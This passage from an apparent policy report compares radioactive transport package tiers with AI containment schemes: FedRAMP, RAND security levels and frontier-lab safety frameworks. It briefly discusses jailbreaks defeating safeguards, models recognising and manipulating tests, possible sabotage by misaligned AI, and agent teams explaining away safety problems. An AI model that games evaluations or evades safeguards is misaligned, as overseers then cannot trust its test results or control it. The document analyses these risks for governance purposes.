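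The package had not been in a crash or a fire. The iridium was still inside, so the package had met the aim of containment, but it had not controlled the external dose rate. NRC reviewers later raised a similar concern about the TRUPACT-II.

The second case involved a much smaller source. In January 2023, a truck carried a density gauge about 1,400 km from Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine in Western Australia to Perth. The gauge contained a caesium-137 capsule 8 mm long and 6 mm wide. When workers opened the package on 25 January, they found that the gauge had come apart and that a bolt and the capsule were missing. The authorities suspected that vibration had loosened the parts and that the capsule had dropped through the bolt hole onto the road. A search team with vehicle-mounted radiation detectors found the capsule beside the highway on 1 February.

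The capsule's activity was 19 GBq, about 1% of the A1 for caesium-137 and well within the limit for a Type A package. But without shielding, it would give a person standing 1 metre away roughly a year's natural background dose in an hour or two, and someone who put it in a pocket could suffer serious burns. The equipment and packaging around the capsule failed, but the capsule itself stayed intact, so it did not spread caesium along the road.

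Neither case suggests that the tests need a higher drop or a hotter fire. The IAEA's general design rules already cover loosening by vibration, but its standard performance tests do not include vibration. Preventing this kind of failure depends on the designer, the person who closes the package and checks before departure. Measuring radiation during the journey can also help, since it would reveal a missing source or displaced contents even if the box looked undamaged.

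### Reactors that travel with their fuel

Transportable microreactors pose a new difficulty for the standard tests. A factory could build and fuel a small reactor, send it to a remote site and later take it away for refuelling or disposal. On the return journey, the fuel would be highly radioactive, so the reactor would need protection comparable to a used-fuel cask's.

An ordinary cask only has to contain and shield its load. A reactor also has to produce power, so it has pipes, control equipment and openings that could be weak points in a 9 m drop. Thick steel around the whole unit would help, but it would add weight, and an American truck without a special permit can weigh only about 36 tonnes, including its load.

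Project Pele, a US Defense Department programme to build a mobile reactor, has made this a practical problem. Prins (2023), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, developed four event trees for transporting such a reactor by different modes. She used RADTRAN, the program used in the NRC's risk studies, to estimate the consequences of a release, and included a case study of the effects on water.

Supporters of risk-based approval want regulators to consider calculations like these when a reactor cannot pass every test. If a journey has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident, and one accident in 1,000 is severe enough to cause a release, the chance of a release on that journey is one in a million. The developer would then estimate the possible doses and propose ways to reduce the risk, such as a lower speed, an escort or a route that avoids tunnels and rivers.

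In the United States, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have proposed a framework of this kind, in which a developer would ask the NRC for exemptions from particular requirements. The NRC would have to decide how small a risk is acceptable, which it does not have to do for each design under the standard tests.

IAEA guidance for the 2018 edition lists some design requirements that a Type B(M) package can miss if extra operational controls make up for them, but the limits on releases after the accident tests are not among them. For a reactor that cannot meet those limits, the most obvious international route in 2026 is a special arrangement under the 2025 edition.

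Risk-based approval would also be harder to reuse than an ordinary certificate. The probability of an accident depends on the route and the vehicle, and the consequences depend on how long the reactor has run and how long its fuel has cooled. If any of these changed significantly, the developer would have to repeat at least part of the analysis.

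## Containment tiers that already exist for data and for AI models

Authorities already approve some computer systems before anyone chooses what data they will hold. US federal agencies rate their information by the harm its loss would cause, and a cloud company can be certified at a set security level before it receives a particular agency's data. Since 2023, AI developers, researchers and the European Union have drawn up comparable schemes that match safeguards to the danger a model poses, but these rely far more on the developer's own judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has stopped defining its future tiers in advance.

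### How agencies match data to a cloud service

The federal scheme starts with the data. Congress gave the job of devising security categories to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the laboratory that simulated the Baltimore tunnel fire. The result was NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. Agencies consider three kinds of loss: someone could read the information without permission (confidentiality), alter or destroy it (integrity), or stop the agency from using it (availability). They rate the possible harm from each:

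- **Low:** limited harm, such as a minor financial loss.
- **Moderate:** serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or an injury that does not threaten life.
- **High:** severe or catastrophic harm, which can include deaths.

The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. NIST bases the categories on potential impact and expects agencies to combine them with threat and vulnerability information when assessing risk. Like A2, a rating therefore describes how bad a failure would be but not how likely it is.

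A2 comes from dose calculations, while a FIPS 199 rating depends on an official's judgement, and two officials may disagree. Small quantities of several radionuclides can add up to require a stronger package, but an agency gives a system the highest rating among its datasets, so a system with ten moderate datasets is normally still rated moderate. NIST's guidance lets the agency raise the level if losing the whole collection would do more damage than losing its parts.

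The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the cloud services that hold the data. It used to label them low, moderate or high too, but FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) replaces those labels with four classes. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, matches them to the old levels as follows:

| New class | Old level | Who can sponsor the certification |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ready or pilot | An agency or FedRAMP itself |
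| B | Low | An agency or FedRAMP itself |
| C | Moderate | An agency or FedRAMP itself |
| D | High | An agency only |

The data and the container now have separate labels. FedRAMP also renamed its approval from "authorization" to "certification". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the new name is meant to avoid confusion with an authorization to operate, the separate approval each agency gives before it uses a service.

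A provider can obtain certification in classes A to C without having any agency as a customer. FedRAMP (2026) expects providers to invest in higher levels of assurance as agencies become interested. Class D, which has more than 400 security controls, requires an agency's backing from the start. Approval at the top of the scale is harder to obtain in advance, as it is for Type B packages, although Type B approval is tied to a list of permitted contents rather than to a customer. Other agencies can later use the same Class D service.

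A cloud service also changes much more often than a steel cask. New rules require providers to update their certification documents automatically as changes occur, according to the news site FedScoop. Providers have been able to adopt the rules voluntarily since 4 July 2026 and must follow them from 1 January 2027.

As in radioactive transport, old and new approvals will overlap. FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under its older process, Rev5, on 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. Elevate Consult reports that Class D is available only through Rev5, so FedRAMP would have to open another route before June 2027 for new services to keep qualifying for that class.

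### One dataset from rating to upload

Suppose an agency wants to move 50,000 farm loan applications to a cloud service. The files contain names, bank details and Social Security numbers. A thief could use them for fraud, which would seriously harm the applicants without endangering their lives, so the agency rates confidentiality as moderate. Altered records could send money to the wrong accounts, so integrity is also moderate. Staff could work from paper for a few days, so availability is low. In FIPS 199 notation, the result is:

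{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The highest rating is moderate, so the agency looks for a Class C service. It might choose one that was certified a year earlier, before anyone at the provider knew about the loan files. The agency reads the provider's security documents and sets up its own part of the protection, such as deciding which employees can open the files. One of its officials then accepts the remaining risk and signs the authorization to operate. The agency uploads the data only after the official has signed.

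Now suppose the agency wants to add the home addresses of witnesses in a loan fraud case. If a leak could get a witness killed, the confidentiality rating rises to high. The Class C service is no longer suitable, although it has not changed. The agency must find a Class D service or keep the addresses somewhere else.

This is very close to what a pre-certified tier for AI would need, and it works with only three rough levels of harm. However, loan files are passive, whereas some AI models might help an intruder and look for a way out.

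### Security levels based on the attacker

The most container-like scheme for AI comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a system is likely to stop:

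| Level | Attack | Approximate resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
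| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

None of these definitions mentions a particular model, so a developer could build an SL3 data centre before deciding what to train in it. RAND also suggests measures for reaching each level, but it does not inspect or certify anyone.

One of its ideas for strong protection is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill a terabyte (a million megabytes) and the outgoing connection carries at most one megabyte per second, copying them all would take more than 11 days. This resembles the hourly release limit for a Type B package. The protection still depends on the contents, because a model a tenth of the size could be copied in little more than a day.

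RAND's security levels deal almost entirely with deliberate attacks, which the IAEA's package tests do not cover. This makes an SL rating less durable than a Type B certificate, because attackers learn new methods and find new flaws in software, while the force of a 9 m drop stays the same. A data centre that meets SL4 one year may not meet it the next, even if its owner changes nothing.

A company acting alone may also be unable to reach the highest level, SL5. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on a standard that developers could start building towards before they need it. Anthropic (2026) reported in April 2026 that it had launched its own research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers.

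RAND does not specify which models need which level, but Google DeepMind attempts this in its Frontier Safety Framework. The third version, from September 2025, sets out critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. The company recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

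This is the nearest AI equivalent to choosing a package type from A1 and A2. The company classifies the model by what it can do, and the class corresponds to a level of security against theft that someone else has defined. Under the same framework, Google DeepMind also prepares a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the levels for misuse. The safety case is a structured argument that the company's safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It covers a specific model and the way people will use it, and the company's own governance bodies decide whether it is good enough.

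### How Anthropic separated models from safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. At first, an ASL could describe both a model and its safeguards. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI.

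In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "AI Safety Level" (ASL) for both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. An ASL now meant only a set of safeguards, and capability thresholds described what a model could do. This let Anthropic strengthen protection in response to a specific dangerous ability without moving the whole model into a broad category. FedRAMP made a similar change in 2026, when it stopped using the same labels for data and cloud services.

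The safeguards included a security standard, which protected the weights from theft, and a deployment standard, which limited the harm people could do with a model through Anthropic's own products. These are roughly comparable to containment and shielding, respectively, in a transport package.

In Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3, the deployment measures depend more on what makes a model dangerous than the security measures do. For security, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. Most of these measures would suit any valuable model. For deployment, it planned to check users, screen requests and answers with classifiers (separate AI programs), review conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around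 the safeguards). The developer has to choose which subjects the classifiers block, and so needs some idea of what makes the model dangerous.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025. In the same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to resist. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. Because the meaning of ASL-3 changed under the same name, an outside certificate would have to state which version of the tier it covers, just as a package approval depends on the edition of the IAEA regulations.

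### From lists of controls to arguments

In the third version of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic kept ASLs to describe its present safeguards but stopped using them to define what future models would need. It had found a fixed list of controls too rigid and had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest levels alone.

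The version in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists four thresholds. For each, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument for safety:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through the product or with stolen weights |
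| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace or dramatically accelerate top research teams | Neither state-backed users nor the company's own staff can use it to cause a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one itself; security near SL4 |

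The third threshold has no equivalent in the transport rules. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which radioactive material can't do.

Anthropic does not promise to meet all these recommendations on its own. It separates them from its own plans because it fears that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. For the first threshold, for example, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the wider recommendation, but does not guarantee that it will.

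The recommended security also depends on who else follows the rules. In the fourth row, Anthropic wants protection even against users backed by leading states, although RAND designed SL4 to stop only the standard operations of such states. Anthropic adds that the requirement should match the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime for the industry, so developers within the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. A2 has no such condition, so a gram of plutonium needs the same package regardless of how neighbouring countries behave.

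The move from lists to arguments makes advance certification harder. An inspector could check a list of ASL-3 controls in an empty data centre, but an argument about catastrophic harm needs some description of the model. Anthropic leaves one way around this by accepting that a developer might make a single argument for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. That would work much like the bounding contents in a Type B application, provided the developer could identify the most dangerous model in the category.

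### The European code

The European Union has given this approach some legal force but has not defined common tiers. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this class. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

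For each of these risks, the provider defines its own tiers. They must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached, so the provider has to plan for a more dangerous model before it exists. The provider also names the attackers that its security should resist, including insiders, and explains how its safeguards will resist them. Two companies can follow the code with different tiers, so a "tier 2" model at one may not belong in tier 2 at the other.

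The code also lets a provider do less testing if it shows that a new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The IAEA likewise accepts earlier tests on a sufficiently similar package. The code's security rules exempt models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing them. A model could therefore stop needing a strong container because another company had published the weights of a more capable model.

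Providers send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or no suitable evaluator is available. The Commission can fine providers that break the underlying law, but the AI Office doesn't certify a data centre for later use with any model of a given class.

### Who defines the tier and who checks it

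| Scheme | What it classifies | What a tier requires | Does the definition depend on a particular model or dataset? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) rules | Data by potential harm; cloud services by security | A set of security controls | No | Assessors and FedRAMP, then the agency |
| RAND's security levels | Systems that hold weights | Resistance to a given class of attacker | No | Nobody by default |
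| Google DeepMind's framework | Models by dangerous capability | Security near SL2, SL3 or SL4, and often a safety case | Security level: no; safety case: yes | Mainly the company |
| Anthropic's policy | Models by capability and use | A strong argument for safety; ASL-3 describes present safeguards | Thresholds: no; arguments: usually | Mainly the company, with some outside review |
| EU code | Models by tiers that each provider defines | Safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Tiers: partly; reports: yes | The provider, outside evaluators and the AI Office |

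The AI schemes separate contents from container best when they protect against theft of the model's weights. The separation is weaker when the danger comes from the model's answers or its own actions, because the safeguards then have to fit what the model can do.

They also have weaker independent checks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. At least 200 employees receive the full report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

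An outside review of the report's conclusions is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

This resembles self-certification for Type A packages, but without a limit like A1 or A2 on the harm a mistake can do. The AI schemes rely on the company's own judgement even for its most capable models. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, which would be close to the role of a competent authority.

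### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's latest models have the same contents but two kinds of protection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it. Anthropic released the previous version in the same way, and its *System Card* (2026) from September describes "two configurations" of one model.

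When a Fable user asks about a sensitive subject, the safeguards may send the question to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards if the restrictions hinder their legitimate work. The restrictions may have little effect on other work. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

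The model is equally capable in both versions, so its capabilities alone can't determine which safeguards a user gets. For Mythos, Anthropic vets users to make up for the weaker filters. Anthropic called this kind of vetting a "compensating control" in its 2024 plans. Special arrangements for radioactive shipments use the same principle, but a public authority judges whether the measures are sufficient, while Anthropic itself decides who can use Mythos.

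The two versions don't need different protection against theft. The classifiers are separate programs, so a thief who copied either version's weights would get the same model without the classifiers. A certificate for a data centre could cover the security of both versions, but it would provide little information about what users of either one could do with the answers.

Outsiders also disagree about which thresholds the model has reached. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the threshold for new biological weapons, but objected to the decision that it had not reached the one for automated research. That decision affects who checks the model as well as how Anthropic protects it, because crossing the threshold is one of the conditions for compulsory outside review.

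Three weeks after the release, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The July policy allows such a pause at any time but requires a delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

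## Whether an AI model can be given a hazard measure like A2

AI developers sort models by what they can do, but they have no number that works like A2. A consignor finds the package type by dividing an activity by a published limit, while AI developers study test results and argue about whether a model crosses a threshold.

A2 is useful because radioactive material meets, or nearly meets, six conditions:

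- Laboratories can measure activity, and two of them will get much the same result.
- Harm grows in proportion to the quantity. Radiation specialists assume that inhaling twice as much of a radionuclide gives twice the dose.
- Hazards add up, so a consignor can sum the fractions for a mixed load.
- The quantity changes predictably. Half of any caesium-137 source decays in about 30 years.
- Everyone uses the same reference harm. For inhalation, it is a dose of 50 mSv to a person near an accident.
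- Everyone uses the same release scenario, in which that person breathes in a millionth of the contents.

A2 values depend on the physics of radioactive decay, but also on a reference dose and a release scenario, which are conventions. In 2025, a new dose calculation cut the A2 of lead-212 by a factor of about 220. A hazard measure for AI could also rest on rough conventions, but it would still need a quantity that different developers can measure in the same way and some evidence linking that quantity to harm.

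### The inhalation formula, term by term

For many alpha emitters, inhalation determines A2. The Q system calculates it as follows:

A2 = reference dose / (fraction of contents inhaled × dose per becquerel inhaled)

For plutonium-239, the reference dose is 0.05 Sv, the fraction inhaled is a millionth, and each becquerel inhaled gives a dose of about 0.00005 Sv. The A2 limit is therefore a billion becquerels, or 0.001 TBq. The fraction inhaled combines two estimates: how much of the contents escapes as fine particles, and how much of that a person breathes in.

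The IAEA wrote this formula only for radionuclides. The table below applies it to AI as an analysis, but this is not an established method.

| Term | Nearest counterpart for an AI model | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training compute, or a score for a dangerous ability | Yes, but its relation to harm is unknown |
| Fraction released | The share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards, or the theft of the weights | Partly, by testing jailbreaks |
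| Fraction inhaled | The share of the model's help that a user can put into practice | Partly, in trials with people |
| Dose per becquerel | The harm that results from each unit of extra ability | No |
| Reference dose | An agreed amount of harm | No; developers use words such as "catastrophic" |

The release term fits badly because a model does not leak like a powder. A thief who copies 1% of the weights probably can't run the model, while one who copies the whole file can duplicate it without limit. Dangerous answers can leak a little at a time, but the rate depends on the attacker. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards mainly target universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards consistently across many questions. A single new universal jailbreak could raise the release fraction from near zero to near one.

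The dose per becquerel is the hardest term to replace for AI. Specialists can calculate it from models of the body and decades of radiation research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where historical data and known failure modes let engineers quantify risk. Advanced AI has no such record, and the harm from misuse also depends on what the user intends.

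### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest candidate to measure. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses 10²⁶ and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training.

Governments chose compute largely because of timing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that regulating particular abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training a model or even after releasing it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, the companies that run data centres may be able to verify it, and developers can estimate it before they build the model. A consignor likewise knows the activity of a load before choosing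 a package.

The link from compute to harm is much weaker than the link from activity to dose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the scaling laws relating compute to performance are empirical observations, not scientific laws. The California report adds that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and that the total doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. Unlike A2, neither legal threshold is derived from a reference harm.

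Compute also fails the condition that any change in hazard be predictable. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after a little over three years. Caesium-137 becomes less hazardous at a known rate, but researchers can only estimate afterwards how quickly the ability achievable with a fixed amount of compute has grown.

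One proposed correction is "effective compute", which adjusts the total for efficiency gains. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions this option but points out that better data and new model designs can raise capability without more compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a simpler remedy, a panel of experts that meets regularly to revise the threshold. That would keep the threshold current, but the panel would need some other way to judge how dangerous models had become.

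A compute threshold can also miss work done after the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways around a threshold. Developers can let a model do more computation when it answers a question, train a smaller model to reproduce much of a larger one's ability, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute. California's law counts the fine-tuning, but adding 1% to 10²⁶ operations barely changes the total, even if the model has learned something dangerous.

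Compute is more defensible as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use it mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) goes further and argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well. It distinguishes requiring a company to register a model, where a mistake does little harm, from restricting how the company may release it, which requires carefully weighing drawbacks and benefits. Choosing a containment tier is closer to restricting release, because an error could leave a dangerous model poorly protected or needlessly contain a harmless one.

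### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations come closer to measuring the hazard because they test whether a model can help with something dangerous. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop hypothetical weapons scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts gave a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

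These scores put models in a rough order but are not quantities. A score of 4 does not mean twice as much danger as a score of 2, and adding a biology score to a chemistry score would be meaningless. The experts also disagree far more than two competent laboratories normally would when measuring a caesium source.

Automated tests are easier to repeat, but their results depend on the test version. On Anthropic's updated version of a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the older version, they scored 0.56 and 0.59, respectively. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. All four scores are more than twice the human expert average of 0.22, so the test is now a poor way to tell recent models apart.

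A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Models often refuse dangerous requests, so Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a version without the usual training against harmful answers. Even this version occasionally refused or performed below its ability. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed expert knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

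Skilled help can make a large difference to how capable a model appears. In one exercise, Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant disease specialists from those with general microbiologists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The same model might have looked less capable if the biologists had worked without the AI specialists. Containment therefore has to be strong enough for the most a model could do, and an evaluation gives only a lower limit on that.

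Outside evaluators have less time and access than the developer. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and used five tasks to test whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The paper's criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in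 which direction. The audits were not biology tests, but the criticism applies to any evaluation. Without knowing the direction of the bias, evaluators can't correct for it the way engineers correct an instrument with a known bias.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A score on a test doesn't show how much a model helps a real person, so some researchers measure the person's performance instead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models had no safety classifiers,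 so the trial tested them without one layer of containment.

In the main result, four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

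Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Too few people finished for the trial to give a firmer answer. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

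This comes closest to measuring the "fraction inhaled", and it does not support the idea that harm rises in proportion to exposure. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues say "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". That evidence is weak, because participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. But the trial does show why people can have access to the models without benefiting. The models' answers for the DNA task often contained wrong sequences and reagents, and novices could not always recognize the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

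The trial's result is a poor basis for setting a limit. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants practised the steps separately instead of completing a whole project. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial didn't cover experts, who matter most for new types of weapon, and the models have improved greatly since. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants before the trial ended. A trial of this size would have to be repeated for almost every generation of models, whereas an estimate of the dose per becquerel stays useful for decades.

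### Why the risks of several agents may not add

Adding up hazards works for a mixed radioactive load, but it may not work for AI agents, which act with some independence and can behave differently in a team than they do alone.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

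The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The difference from a single agent, in percentage points, varied widely by model:

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

Mythos Preview's 59-point drop means missing about 16 more of the 28 sepsis cases in the test data. But on another task, it had the smallest gap of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator can't forecast a team's behaviour from tests on a single agent.

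Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program, checked the whole system less often, and were more likely to ignore or explain away a problem outside their assignment. Teams returned to roughly the single-agent level when the manager wrote a safety specification and made one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety. The model and the number of agents stayed the same, so the hazard depended on how the team was organized as well as on what it contained.

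Criticality is a closer parallel than A2 because engineers have to analyse packages as a group as well as individually. The comparison is limited because these experiments measured a trade-off between safety and cost in simulated work, not a catastrophe. But Srinivasan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which attackers combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone, a risk that adding two low scores would not have revealed.

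### What developers do without a measurement

Developers have to choose safeguards even when they can't measure the hazard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards without determining whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, this let the company test and refine the safeguards before they became necessary. It could remove or adjust them if further evaluation showed the model was below the threshold. OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 when it treated a new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

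The IAEA's default values for unknown nuclides follow the same precautionary logic. The default A2 for a load with no data is at least as low as that of every listed nuclide, so it covers the worst case on the list. But Anthropic had no list of possible models from which to take a worst case. It had to establish separately that Opus 4 did not need safeguards stronger than ASL-3, which meant putting an upper limit on a hazard it could not measure well.

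The uncertainty has also lasted much longer than it would for an unlabelled caesium source. In 2026, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1, its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon. It treated the model as though it had. Once suitable safeguards are in place, the company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible, but it reduces the incentive to develop a better measure.

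This kind of caution is harder to apply to CB-2, the threshold for new types of weapon, because the recommended security is much more demanding. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because several weaknesses still limited the model's ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic nevertheless gave it the expanded biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5. In practice, these models had a level of protection between the two thresholds.

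The evidence about Mythos 5.2 in November was mixed. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle but frequent errors of judgement.

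Mowshowitz accepted the CB-2 decision but doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also asked what higher number would have changed the decision, which is hard to answer. A consignor knows in advance that 1.1 A2 is too much for a Type A package, but Anthropic has not said how many working days would be too many. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the CB-2 decision for that earlier model depended mostly on its failures of judgement and originality in exercises with people. A developer can't easily turn such failures into a fixed numerical limit.

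### The case for coarse classes

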